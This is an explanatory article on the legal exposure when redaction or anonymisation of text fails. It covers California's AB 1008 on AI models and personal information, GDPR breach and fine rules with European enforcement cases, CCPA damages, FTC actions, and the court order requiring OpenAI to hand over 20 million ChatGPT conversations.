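California addressed the same question in 2024 with Assembly Bill 1008, which specifies that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The change took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the *California Legislative Session Roundup* by EPIC, a privacy advocacy group.

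An earlier version referred to "the model weights of artificial neural networks" instead. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) records industry groups' objection that weights are only mathematical values and contain no personal data, which would make deletion requests difficult or impossible to handle. The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, replied that a language model is effectively a form of compression, like a zip file. She argued that without the bill, a company could avoid the CCPA by putting personal information into a model and passing the model to a buyer. She nevertheless agreed to the present wording to make the provision clearer.

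The new wording leaves it unclear whether the model itself contains personal information. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, point out that the law does not define "system", which could include the user interface and other software around a model. If a filter reliably stops a chatbot from revealing Marta's account number, the company could argue that the system is not capable of outputting it, even if the model alone would be. The law also sets no minimum likelihood, so on a literal reading, a system that reveals the number once in a million attempts is capable of outputting it. The EDPB instead asks whether the likelihood is insignificant.

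This matters when Marta asks the company to delete her information. As Francis and colleagues report, an analysis for the Assembly suggested four ways to comply:

- filtering the system's inputs and outputs;
- leaving the consumer's information out of the training data;
- fine-tuning the model so that it no longer outputs the information;
- changing the model's parameters directly.

Filtering is probably the cheapest option, but the company has to keep some of Marta's information to recognise and block it. Removing her ticket from the training data does not change a model already trained on it. Technology Law's *California legislature clarifies privacy obligations for AI models* (2024), a law firm's article, suggests blocking the information temporarily and retraining the model without it every 90 days, the longest the company can take to handle a request. According to the article, this is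 likely to be practical only for smaller models that a company runs itself.

If a model contains personal information, selling or licensing it may carry the same duties as selling a customer database. A company could avoid these duties by training only on deidentified information, but deidentifying information takes more than masking names and account numbers.

### Fine-tuning on redacted support tickets

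Suppose the parcel company downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on 10,000 masked tickets to draft replies to customers. The tickets are still personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for the training and an exemption for any health details. It should also check how the original developer trained the model, because it may be acquiring personal data from that training too.

Under the CNIL's method, the company would almost certainly have to test the fine-tuned model for leaks, because the model generates text and its training data includes personal data with unusual individual stories. Unlike an outside attacker, the company knows what to look for. It can prompt the model with the opening words of thousands of tickets and search the answers for its customers' names and account numbers.

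Some matches will be coincidences. If the company has 10,000 customers with eight-digit account numbers, and the model generates a million such numbers at random, about 100 will belong to real customers. The company should therefore check whether a number appears with the right name, and whether the original model, which was not trained on the tickets, produces as many matches. It should also search for distinctive phrases such as "only music school".

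The result matters most if customers can use the model directly, because any of them could receive another customer's details. If only a few employees use it to draft replies, fewer people can try to extract personal data, but the model may still contain some. In California, the company must also be ready to block or remove a customer's information on request.

The company could reduce the risk by training on one-sentence summaries instead of masked tickets, though a model that writes replies may need the fuller text. It could also fine-tune on synthetic complaints about the same kinds of problem. If the model needs facts from real tickets, the company can keep those tickets in a separate database that the model searches when it drafts a reply. If Marta asks the company to erase her ticket, it can delete the ticket from the database without retraining the model.

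## What can a missed identifier cost under the GDPR?

A missed name in one document may lead to little more than a breach report and a few hundred euros in compensation, but wrongly treating a whole dataset as anonymous can cost an organisation millions. In September 2026 the Italian data protection authority fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over records of about a million patients that it had called anonymous.

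### A leaked name and a mislabelled dataset

Suppose the parcel company sends 10,000 masked tickets to a university. The tool has missed "Keller" in one of them, and a researcher reads it. The company has disclosed Marta's name, her complaint and her need for an inhaler to someone who had no reason to know who she is. This is mainly a security failure. The company can ask the university to delete the ticket. It can also send a corrected copy and find out why the tool missed the name.

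Suppose the tool masks every name and account number but leaves the cello, the school and the fire. The company believes the file is anonymous, so it keeps the file indefinitely, shares it with partners and tells its customers nothing. If the file is still personal data, the company has probably lacked a legal basis for these uses, an exemption for the health details, adequate notice and a retention limit, and correcting one ticket would not fix these failures.

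A single surname can also lead to the larger failure, because under the EDPB's draft guidelines one identifiable ticket brings the whole file under the GDPR unless the company handles that ticket separately. "Keller" could therefore defeat a claim that all 10,000 tickets are anonymous. The surname would only be a leak if the company had treated the masked tickets as personal data from the start, with a legal basis and a deletion date.

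### When is a missed name a notifiable breach?

The GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads, even by accident, to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. If the tool misses a surname in a file that only authorised staff can open, that is an error but not yet a breach. It probably becomes a breach when the company sends the file to the university. The company didn't mean to disclose the name, and accidental disclosure is enough, even if the company objects that its security worked because it meant to send the file.

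What the company must do next depends on the risk to the people concerned:

- If a risk is unlikely, it only has to record the breach internally.
- If there is a risk, Article 33 requires it to notify the supervisory authority.
- If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires it to tell the people affected.

If one researcher sees Marta's surname, reports it and deletes the ticket, the company can probably just record the breach. The EDPB's separate guidance on breaches accepts that harm may be unlikely when the controller can trust the recipient. If the company has published the ticket on its website, strangers can learn that Marta has asthma, so the company should notify the authority and probably Marta too.

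The company must notify the authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. According to the EDPB's guidance, a controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the university emails on Monday morning and the company finds "Keller" in the file at noon, the deadline is noon on Thursday. A later notification must explain the delay. An outside redaction service that discovers a breach must tell the company without undue delay, but has no 72-hour limit.

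The notification should give the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. This is difficult after a redaction failure, because the researcher has reported one name and the tool cannot list the others it missed. If each ticket contains three details, the tool has a recall of 98%, and its errors are independent, about 590 of the 10,000 tickets would still contain at least one of those details. The company would have to search the file again, perhaps by comparing it with its customer list. It can notify the authority first and supply the figures later.

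A mislabelled dataset leads to a breach if the company shares or publishes it, because outsiders then receive personal data that the company never meant to disclose. If the company only kept the masked tickets too long on its own secure servers, it still broke the law, but there was no breach because its security did not fail.

### When a theft undoes anonymity

Data can also become identifiable without any change to the file. Suppose the company rewrites each ticket as a single sentence and gives the sentences to the university, and they are anonymous in the university's hands. Thieves then break into the company's servers and publish the original messages in the same order as the sentences. Anyone with both files can now match each sentence to its original message.

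The company has to deal with the theft of the originals regardless, because they were always personal data. The university has had no break-in, but its file may no longer be anonymous, so it should stop sharing the file until it has checked. If thieves later steal the university's copy, the university may have to report its own breach.

### Breach reporting under the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would require organisations to notify the authority only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, which is the current threshold for telling the people affected. It would also extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and let organisations report through a single EU portal. Under these rules, the company would not have to report one surname seen by one researcher, and it would have an extra day to count the other identifiers it missed.

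The Council of the EU presented its October 2026 position as a way to streamline cyber reporting and privacy rules. The proposed changes are not yet law, so the GDPR's 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches still applies.

### How high a fine can go

Article 83 sets two maximum fines. Each is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, whichever is higher.

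| | Up to €10 million or 2% | Up to €20 million or 4% |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaked name** | Inadequate security, failure to report the breach | Violation of the confidentiality principle |
| **Mislabelled dataset** | No impact assessment, no data protection by design, no processor contract | No legal basis, no exemption for health data, no notice, excessive retention |

The percentages exceed the fixed sums only when turnover is above €500 million. A parcel company with a turnover of €200 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €20 million, although 4% of its turnover is €8 million. If several infringements arise from the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious one.

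These are upper limits, and most fines are far lower. An authority has to consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected, what the organisation did to limit the damage, and whether the organisation itself reported the infringement. In *Land Hessen* (2024) the Court of Justice confirmed that an authority need not impose a fine if the controller has already put matters right. A company that finds one missed surname, reports it where necessary and corrects its process has a fair chance of avoiding a fine.

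### Is it negligent to rely on the tool?

An authority can fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Court established this in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company that kept tenants' data for too long. But the Court set a low bar for negligence. A controller is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, whether or not it knew it was breaking the GDPR. The authority does not have to show that any manager knew. In a judgment the same day about a Lithuanian health app, the Court added that an authority can fine a controller for what a processor does on its behalf.

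OpenAI advises users to test Privacy Filter on their own text. A company that publishes the model's output without doing so would find it hard to claim that it could not have known about the risk. OpenAI's disclaimer is especially damaging if the company has called the output anonymous, because OpenAI declines to promise anonymity.

However, a disclaimer does not make every missed name negligent. The GDPR requires appropriate security, not perfect security, and no available tool finds everything. If the company measured the tool's recall on its own tickets, sent the difficult ones to reviewers and limited who could see the results, one missed surname is weak evidence of negligence. The same reasoning helps a company whose anonymous data becomes identifiable through an unforeseeable technique. The EDPB refers to *Deutsche Wohnen* for the conditions of liability in such a case, so fault still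 matters.

In October 2026 the Norwegian data protection authority fined Xandr, an advertising technology company now owned by Microsoft, over data about users of the dating app Grindr. According to the EDPB's *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing*, the authority held that advertising identifiers, IP addresses and the fact that someone used Grindr were personal data. Relying on consent that Grindr had collected did not protect Xandr, because that consent was invalid. The fine did not depend on a failed attempt to anonymise the data.

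Xandr argued that it was following Grindr's instructions and that Grindr was responsible for obtaining consent (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*). The authority replied that "accountability cannot be outsourced" and found the infringements at least negligent. It would probably say the same to a company that trusted a vendor's claim of 98% recall without checking it. The authority based the fine on Xandr's revenue instead of Microsoft's, which put the maximum at €20 million. Xandr can still appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board.

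### Four companies that called their data anonymous

The closest European precedents are the four cases below, which concern patient records, browsing histories and taxi journeys. They show what authorities look for in data after names have been removed. None of them involved free text redacted by software, so we can only infer how they apply to a redaction tool.

**IQVIA.** The Italian case includes both a mislabelled dataset and details that should not have been there. IQVIA's database drew on the records of about 800 family doctors. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) explains that IQVIA commissioned an add-on that extracted records from the doctors' practice software, and that each doctor received the software free in return. IQVIA used the data for studies that drug companies requested.

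IQVIA said it had removed the patients' names, but each patient kept the same code for years, and that code linked their year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data. The Italian authority concluded that someone could single out patients and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the database also contained directly identifying information about roughly 3,370 patients, including health data for about 3,080 of them.

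That is about one patient in 300. A redaction tool that fully cleaned 99.66% of patients' records would score very well on most benchmarks, but it would leave just as many people exposed in a database of this size.

Because the authority found that the data was personal, it also found that IQVIA had no appropriate legal basis for processing it, had not properly informed patients or set suitable retention periods, had carried out no impact assessment, and had inadequate security. It took into account that IQVIA had cooperated and that the doctors had stopped sending data. Rijo reports that they stopped in 2023 but that IQVIA kept using the existing database for studies, to a lesser extent.

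IQVIA has 120 days to make the processing lawful if it wants to continue. Alternatively, it can leave the anonymisation to the doctors, who would have to do it independently. The company has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

**Cegedim.** In 2024 the CNIL fined three companies in the French Cegedim group a total of €1.8 million, including €800,000 for Cegedim Santé, which makes software for doctors. The group ran two databases of health data from doctors and pharmacies. *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that by March 2021 one covered 13.4 million consultations linked to 4 million patient codes, while the other held about 78 million client identifiers. HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* reports that Cegedim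 considered the data anonymous because the company had pseudonymised it.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, rejected the companies' appeals on 13 February 2026 and found the fines proportionate. In its official digest, the court cites *OC v Commission* for the rule that the risk of identification must be insignificant (Conseil d'État, 2026). According to an article on law.co.il (2026), the risk here was especially high for patients with rare treatments, and location data from elsewhere could increase it further.

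Cegedim Santé's €800,000 fine covered a second infringement as well as failed anonymisation. According to the EDPB's *Commercial prospecting*, when doctors looked up a patient's reimbursements on a health insurance service, the software automatically downloaded the records and the company collected them.

In 2019 the Czech antivirus company Avast passed users' browsing histories to Jumpshot, a company that sold data analysis. The Office for Personal Data Protection's *Czech DPA imposed fine of 351 million CZK for GDPR infringement* reports that the data concerned about 100 million users. The data was pseudonymised, but each history carried a unique identifier. The office fined Avast 351 million Czech crowns (about €13.9 million) for transferring the data without a legal basis and failing to inform users properly.

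Avast argued that the data had been anonymised and that nobody could identify the users. It also complained that the authority had described the charges too vaguely for the company to prepare a defence. The president of the Office for Personal Data Protection rejected its administrative appeal and upheld the fine. Avast had stopped the processing in January 2020, before the proceedings began, but it was still fined for what it had done in 2019.

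The authority held that even an incomplete browsing history may be personal data, because someone could re-identify at least some of the users. The EDPB (2025) adds in its summary of the decision that Avast's expertise in cybersecurity made the infringement more serious. A company that sells redaction or security software could expect similarly strict treatment if it mislabelled its own data.

The Danish taxi company Taxa 4x35 deleted customers' names after two years and described the remaining records as anonymised. It kept their phone numbers for another three years, together with details of nearly 9 million journeys. Denmark's data protection authority concluded in 2019 that a phone number could still link a journey, including its pick-up and drop-off addresses, to a customer (JD Supra).

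The company said its database used the phone number as a key and could not work without it. The authority replied that a system's limitations do not justify keeping personal data for three years longer than necessary. It also criticised the company for not documenting how it would repeat the deletions after restoring a backup, according to the law firm Härting. A company that redacts old tickets has the same problem, because restoring a backup could bring back the unredacted text.

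Danish courts decide on fines, so the authority reported Taxa 4x35 to the police and recommended a fine of 1.2 million Danish kroner (about €160,000), according to NJORD Law's *Første bødeoplæg fra Datatilsynet*. The company may have eventually paid a different amount, or nothing.

In all four cases, a code, a browser identifier or a phone number still linked many records to the same person after the name was gone. Surrogate substitution does the same if it replaces Marta's name with "Elena Novak" in all her tickets. Using a different invented name in each ticket would avoid this but would make repeat complaints harder to study.

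The fines do not rise in proportion to the number of people affected. IQVIA's fine was about €7 per patient, and Avast's was about 14 cents per user. Multiplying a per-person figure by 10,000 tickets would therefore be a poor way to estimate the parcel company's fine.

### When customers can claim compensation

A fine goes to the state, so Marta would receive none of it. Under Article 82, she can claim compensation from the company for material damage, such as money lost to fraud, and for non-material damage, such as distress.

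In *Österreichische Post* (2023) the Court of Justice held that an infringement alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. Marta must show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. National courts set the amount under their own rules, and it should compensate the claimant without punishing the company.

The Court held in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that fear of future misuse can count as damage if it is well founded in the circumstances. In that case, hackers had published data on millions of people taken from Bulgaria's tax agency. If Marta's name, account number and complaint are on a public website, she could reasonably worry that a fraudster will pose as the parcel company and offer her a refund.

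A purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not enough for compensation. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024) a German electronics shop gave a customer's purchase and credit documents to the wrong person, and an employee recovered them within half an hour. The Court held that the customer could not claim for fear of misuse if the other person had never learned what the documents contained. If the university deletes the file before anyone opens Marta's ticket, her claim would probably fail for the same reason.

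### Who has to prove what

In the Bulgarian tax case, the Court also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The controller, however, must prove that its measures were appropriate, and national courts must examine the actual measures and the risks they were meant to address. In *MediaMarktSaturn* the Court likewise held that an employee's mistake is not enough to prove that security was inadequate.

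If the same approach applies to redaction, the company would have to show why its tool, settings and checks were appropriate for complaints that sometimes mention illnesses. Marta would not have to explain why the tool missed "Keller". A vendor's average score would not help the company much if the tool is known to miss names like the claimant's.

The company can escape liability if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage, which is difficult to argue if it chose the tool and decided to share the file. If an outside provider is also responsible, Marta can claim the full amount from either company, and the one that pays can recover the other's share.

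### What courts have awarded

Awards for a loss of control over ordinary personal details have been small. In Bulgaria, a woman asked the agency that runs the commercial register to remove her personal details from a company document that was public online and should have been redacted. The agency refused because nobody had supplied a redacted copy. A Bulgarian court awarded her 500 leva, about €255, and the case then reached the Court of Justice as *Agentsia po vpisvaniyata* (2024). The Court held that even a temporary loss of control over personal data can be damage if the person proves that she suffered such damage, however slight.

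In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by a Facebook user whose details had appeared online after strangers collected data on about 533 million accounts. It held that losing control of the data was itself damage, and suggested compensation of about €100 where the claimant could show no further harm.

Claims over more sensitive information can cost far more. Grindr agreed to pay £26 million to about 12,000 users in the United Kingdom, or about £2,167 each, according to PPC Land's *Grindr pays £26m to 12,000 UK users over HIV data*. Grindr settled, so no court decided what the claims were worth, and the case concerned deliberate sharing of data with advertising partners, not a redaction error. But the settlement suggests what a hospital might face if it published poorly redacted notes that revealed patients' HIV status.

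If the parcel company published all 590 incompletely redacted tickets, and each came from a different customer, compensation at €100 per customer would total €59,000. Legal costs could well exceed that. Many customers would never claim, and some of the missed details would be too trivial to identify anyone. A customer whose ticket also mentions an illness could ask for more.

If the company instead kept a mislabelled file of all 10,000 tickets on its own servers, it might owe almost no compensation, because few customers could show they had suffered damage. The authority could still fine the company for having no legal basis, giving no notice and keeping the tickets too long.

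## What can a missed identifier cost in the United States?

In California, a company that leaks badly redacted text may owe each affected customer between $107 and $799, but only if the text exposes certain kinds of data, such as a full name with a social security number. State regulators can also fine the company, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against businesses nationwide that falsely call their data anonymous. A court can also order a company to give redacted text to its opponents in a lawsuit, as OpenAI had to do with 20 million ChatGPT conversations.

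### When customers can sue

The consumer's right to sue over certain data breaches is in section 1798.150 of California's Civil Code. Under the text on FindLaw, Marta would have to show that:

- the breach involved her "nonencrypted and nonredacted personal information", as a narrower law defines it, or her email address with a password or security answer that opens the account;
- the information was subject to "unauthorized access and exfiltration, theft, or disclosure";
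- this happened because the company failed to maintain reasonable security for that kind of information.

If thieves take an encrypted file and cannot decrypt it, customers have no claim under this section, even if the company redacted nothing. If the file is in plain text, the company has to rely on its redaction.

To prove the third point, Marta would need evidence beyond the missed identifier that the company's security was unreasonable, for instance that the company put the file on an open server or never checked what its redaction tool had missed.

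Unlike a claimant under the GDPR, Marta does not have to prove harm from the breach to qualify for statutory damages, which are amounts fixed by law. Federal courts require a concrete injury to hear a case, so a claimant without one may have to sue in state court.

### A much shorter list of data

The CCPA's general definition of personal information covers almost anything that someone could reasonably link to a person. For lawsuits over breaches, the law borrows the definition in section 1798.81.5, an older provision on data security. LegalFix's *Section 1798.81.5* (2019) reproduces a version that requires a person's last name and first name or initial, in combination with at least one of these:

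- a social security, passport, driver's licence or similar government number;
- a financial account or card number, with any code or password needed to use it;
- medical or health insurance information;
- biometric data used to authenticate someone, such as a fingerprint.

The legislature added genetic data in 2021, through the bill in LegiScan's *CA AB825* (2021).

Most of Marta's original message is not on this list. Her account number doesn't count because it is for parcels, not money, and her job, her school and the fire don't count either. Her mention of "my asthma inhaler" might count as medical information, which includes identifiable details of a person's medical history, treatment or diagnosis, because it arguably reveals both a diagnosis and a treatment.

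Other tickets would be clearer cases. Customers send passport numbers to get parcels through customs, and some write "my email is below and the password is cello44" when they cannot log in. A company that wants to limit its exposure to lawsuits should therefore test its tool on these details specifically. Average recall across all personal details is a poor guide, because a tool can find nearly every name and still miss passport numbers.

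### Does masking the name prevent a lawsuit?

Section 1798.81.5 covers a name combined with a listed detail "when either the name or the data elements are not encrypted or redacted". The 2023 text on Justia has the same wording. If a leaked ticket reads "[NAME], passport 512 334 908", the definition, read literally, still covers it because the passport number is visible. The company would have to mask both the name and the number to fall outside the definition.

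This reading makes sense for a half-encrypted database, where the names still exist and a thief may be able to recover them, but it fits redaction less well. If the company has deleted the name, it can argue that the leaked file no longer contains a name "in combination with" anything. It can also point out that section 1798.150 requires the personal information to be "nonredacted", which could mean that both the name and the data combined with it must be visible.

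No court appears to have settled the question, so masking both the name and the medical detail is safer. On the literal reading, even Marta's masked ticket might support a claim, because the inhaler is still visible. If both must be visible, she has no claim under this section, although the newspaper is enough to identify her. She would have no claim even if "Keller" had been missed, because the definition requires a first name or initial as well as a surname.

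Neither section defines "redacted", though some other states' breach laws do. Pennsylvania's, for example, treats a social security number as redacted if no more than the last four digits remain. A California court might accept that approach, but it would have to start from the ordinary meaning of the word. Replacing a passport number with a label clearly counts. Surrogate substitution should count too, since it removes the real number, but a company that leaked its table of replacements along with the tickets would have undone the redaction.

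### Thirty days to put it right

Before suing for statutory damages, Marta must give the company 30 days' written notice of the provisions she believes it violated. If the company cures the violation in that time and states in writing that no more will occur, she cannot claim statutory damages. She can still sue for her actual financial losses without giving notice. If the company later breaks its written statement, she can claim statutory damages for each breach.

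Under the law, introducing reasonable security after a breach does not cure that breach, but the law does not define what would. Masking a passport number in the company's own copy would hardly help if strangers had already downloaded the file. The company would have a better argument that it had cured the leak if it had sent the file only to one university, which deleted it unread.

### What 200,000 leaked tickets could cost

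The statute still gives the original damages range of $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, but it requires adjustments for inflation. *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025* (Cole and Ocampo, 2025) puts the current range at $107 to $799. These amounts and the CCPA's revenue threshold are due to change in January 2027. A consumer whose actual losses are higher can claim those instead.

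Suppose hackers steal 200,000 redacted tickets, each from a different Californian, and 2% still show a full name with a listed detail. Statutory damages for those 4,000 people would be between $428,000 and $3.196 million, before legal costs. The other 196,000 customers would have no claim under this section, even if their complaints were embarrassing.

The range is wide because courts have discretion within it. They consider, among other things, how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the company can afford. A company that tested its redaction and fixed the faults it found should have a better case for the lower end than one that ignored a vendor's warnings. The amount is per consumer, so Marta would count once even if she wrote 40 of the stolen tickets.

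The 2% in this example is not the tool's miss rate. Most parcel complaints never contained a listed detail, so a missed name in them leads to no claim. Suppose instead that 10,000 of the 200,000 original tickets contained both a full name and a passport number, and that the tool independently finds each with 98% recall. The outcome then depends heavily on how a court reads "either".

| What the thieves took | People with a claim | Statutory damages |
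|---|---|---|
| The unredacted tickets | 10,000 | $1.07 million to $7.99 million |
| The redacted tickets, if one visible half is enough | 396 | $42,372 to $316,404 |
| The redacted tickets, if both halves must be visible | 4 | $428 to $3,196 |

The figure in the last row is probably too low, because missed identifiers tend to cluster in the same documents. But even on the least favourable reading, redaction cuts potential damages by about 96%. That saving disappears if the hackers also find the original documents.

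The company would also have to pay for notifying affected residents. California's breach-notification law requires notice when certain unencrypted information is stolen, and since January 2026 companies have generally had 30 days to give it.

### Disclosure without a hack

Redaction failures often occur without theft, as when a company publishes a file or sends it to a partner, believing that the personal data has been removed. Section 1798.150 includes "disclosure" as well as theft, but companies have argued that the section covers only conventional data breaches.

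Some federal judges have rejected that argument. In *M.G. v Therapymatch* (2024), one of the cases in Counsel Stack's *California § 1798.150* (2026), a user of a therapist-matching website alleged that it had passed information about him to Google through tracking software. The court let the claim proceed although no one had hacked into a system. Another judge did the same in *Shah v Capital One* (2025), which also concerned website trackers.

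Both rulings came early in the case, when a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, and neither binds other courts. A claimant must still connect the disclosure to poor security. In *Gershfeld v TeamViewer* (2021), a court dismissed the claim of a customer who was really complaining about an automatic renewal charge.

A redaction failure arguably fits the section better than a tracker, because a company that installs a tracker usually intends to send the data, while a company that publishes a missed passport number has disclosed something it was trying to protect. If the publishing company released 200,000 tickets without checking any of them, a court could reasonably see that as a security failure.

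### Fines and civil penalties

Regulators can also act over data outside the short list. CalPrivacy can impose administrative fines, and the Attorney General can ask a court for civil penalties, for violations of any part of the CCPA, including the general duty to keep personal information reasonably secure. Marta's masked ticket may be too thoroughly redacted for a consumer lawsuit and still be personal information that the company had to protect.

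The maximum CCPA penalty is $2,663 per violation, up from $2,500 before 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). The maximum is $7,988 for intentional violations and those involving consumers under 16, according to Clym's *CCPA Penalties and Fines*. A company cannot be required to pay both a fine and a civil penalty for the same violation. Since 2023, companies have had no automatic right to 30 days to fix a problem before regulators act, although CalPrivacy may consider voluntary corrections.

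These amounts apply per violation, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If a regulator counted one for each of 10,000 customers in a file, the maximum would be $26.63 million. Actual settlements have been far lower. In November 2026 Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million, and FedEx agreed to pay nearly $3 million over claims that it had shared website visitors' personal information with advertisers without telling the visitors or letting them opt out (Law360's *FedEx Hit With $3M Calif. Privacy Fine Over Ad Tracking*).

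### When "deidentified" data turns out to be personal

A company that wrongly believes its tickets are deidentified has usually ignored the CCPA's other requirements too. Suppose the parcel company gives 10,000 masked tickets to a logistics consultancy in return for a discount. If the tickets are personal information, this is probably a sale, because the CCPA defines sales to include exchanges for valuable consideration other than money.

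The company should then have told customers about the sale and let them opt out. Under the Act (text published by the law firm Cooley), it also had to tell them, at or before collection, which categories of information it collected. Its notice may have described the tickets as exempt.

A failed deletion is harder to fix. If 50 customers had asked the company to erase their data and it only masked their tickets, it must now delete the tickets and generally tell the consultancy to do the same. If the consultancy has already passed the tickets on or trained a model on them, full deletion may be impossible.

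No publicised CCPA settlement appears to have depended on a failed redaction or a false claim of deidentification. Clym, which sells compliance software, counted 14 settlements, seven led by the Attorney General and six by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy). The agency's *Board decisions* lists 12 decisions from September 2025 to August 2026. Four were under the CCPA, and the other eight concerned data brokers under a separate law, the Delete Act.

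The absence of cases is weak evidence that companies are deidentifying data properly. Anyone who visits a website can see that an opt-out link is missing, but a regulator can judge a redacted dataset only by obtaining it and trying to identify people. CalPrivacy's new risk assessments may make this easier, since they will show which companies process sensitive information and what safeguards they claim to use.

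### False promises of anonymity

The FTC enforces a general federal ban on deceptive business practices, which has no revenue threshold and does not depend on California's definitions. A company breaks it by making a misleading statement that matters to consumers. In 2022 an FTC official, Kristin Cohen, warned that claims to have anonymised data are often deceptive. In 2024 the agency's staff added that hashing an email address, which turns it into a fixed string of characters, does not make it anonymous. Anyone who has the address can produce the same string and match the two.

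The main example is Avast, which the Czech authority also fined. Avast had told users that its products would stop companies from tracking them online. According to the FTC, Avast's subsidiary Jumpshot sold these users' browsing histories to more than 100 companies. Avast had said it would share data only in anonymous and aggregate form, but the histories included unique identifiers and the exact time of each visit.

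Under the 2024 settlement, Avast paid $16.5 million for the benefit of consumers. It may no longer sell or license browsing data from its own products for advertising. It also had to delete the data it passed to Jumpshot and any products or algorithms Jumpshot derived from that data. If a company has trained a model on badly redacted text, a similar order could cost it more than the payment.

A company that promises to "anonymise your messages" but only masks direct identifiers risks the same accusation. The FTC would look at what customers were likely to understand, so engineers' loose use of the word would not help the company much. The agency usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement, but a company that later violates a settlement order can face penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

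The FTC has no general power over banks, most nonprofits or common carriers. A parcel company might count as a common carrier when it moves parcels, but a retailer with the same notice could not claim that exemption.

Vendors of redaction tools also have to be careful with accuracy claims. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and that its model had been trained mainly on academic writing, which explained the lower figure. A redaction vendor could have a similar problem if it quotes a hospital a 98% recall that was measured on synthetic text.

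### How 20 million conversations became evidence

A judge can also order a company to give redacted text to outsiders. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train their models, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles in its answers, and in May 2024 they asked for the conversations that would show this.

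OpenAI stores tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations in compressed form and must unpack them before searching them, so the two sides negotiated over a sample. The news organisations first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted 20 million. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers, according to *OpenAI slams court order*, an article from November 2025. OpenAI spent more than two months unpacking the conversations and removing identifying details.

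OpenAI wanted to search the sample for conversations related to the plaintiffs' articles and hand over only those, but the plaintiffs wanted all 20 million conversations.

Magistrate Judge Ona Wang sided with the plaintiffs on November 7, 2025. She wrote in *Order* that OpenAI had not explained why its own "exhaustive de-identification" and a protective order, which restricts what the parties can do with evidence, were inadequate protections. She also cited a case in which a court had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of 5 million records.

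### OpenAI's case against disclosure

OpenAI (2025) asked the district judge to set the order aside. It argued that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the conversations were likely to be relevant by the plaintiffs' own estimate, or between 200 and 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. The rest would include letters to partners, questions about immigration status and plans for personal finances, written by people unconnected to the case.

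OpenAI relied on two earlier decisions. In *SEC v Rajaratnam* (2010), an appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped calls because the judge had not limited the order to relevant calls. In *Nichols v Noom* (2021), a judge had required search terms before customers' chats with a weight-loss coach could be disclosed.

OpenAI also argued that its redaction had limits. A conversation can be private without identifying anyone, and OpenAI's process was not designed to remove such material. Removing identifiers also does not guarantee anonymity. OpenAI cited AOL's 2006 release of search queries from 650,000 users, after which two *New York Times* reporters identified one of the users from her searches.

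The better OpenAI's redaction was, the weaker its grounds for withholding the conversations, so it had to describe its own process as meaningful but insufficient. Most research on re-identification supports that description. Even if the process left only one conversation in 10,000 identifiable, the sample would contain 2,000 identifiable conversations.

Judge Wang refused to reconsider in early December. She did not accept that the plaintiffs had conceded that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, and reasoned that conversations without any copied text could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. For example, OpenAI might argue at trial that most people use ChatGPT for something other than reading the news, and the plaintiffs would need the data to check that claim. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) then repeated its objection and added an objection to sharing the sample with the authors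 and other class plaintiffs.

### Why the district judge agreed

On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. A district judge can overturn a magistrate judge's ruling of this kind only if it is clearly wrong or contrary to law, and Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests against the relevance of the documents" (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*).

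*When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) describes three protections that persuaded Stein: the parties had reduced tens of billions of conversations to 20 million, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and the protective order applied. Stein also found the wiretap case different because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

OpenAI had argued that the court should choose the option least burdensome to users. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that Stein found no case law to support this argument, and no error in Wang's failure to explain why she had rejected search terms. According to OpenAI, the plaintiffs would be allowed to search the conversations but not to copy or print anything not directly relevant.

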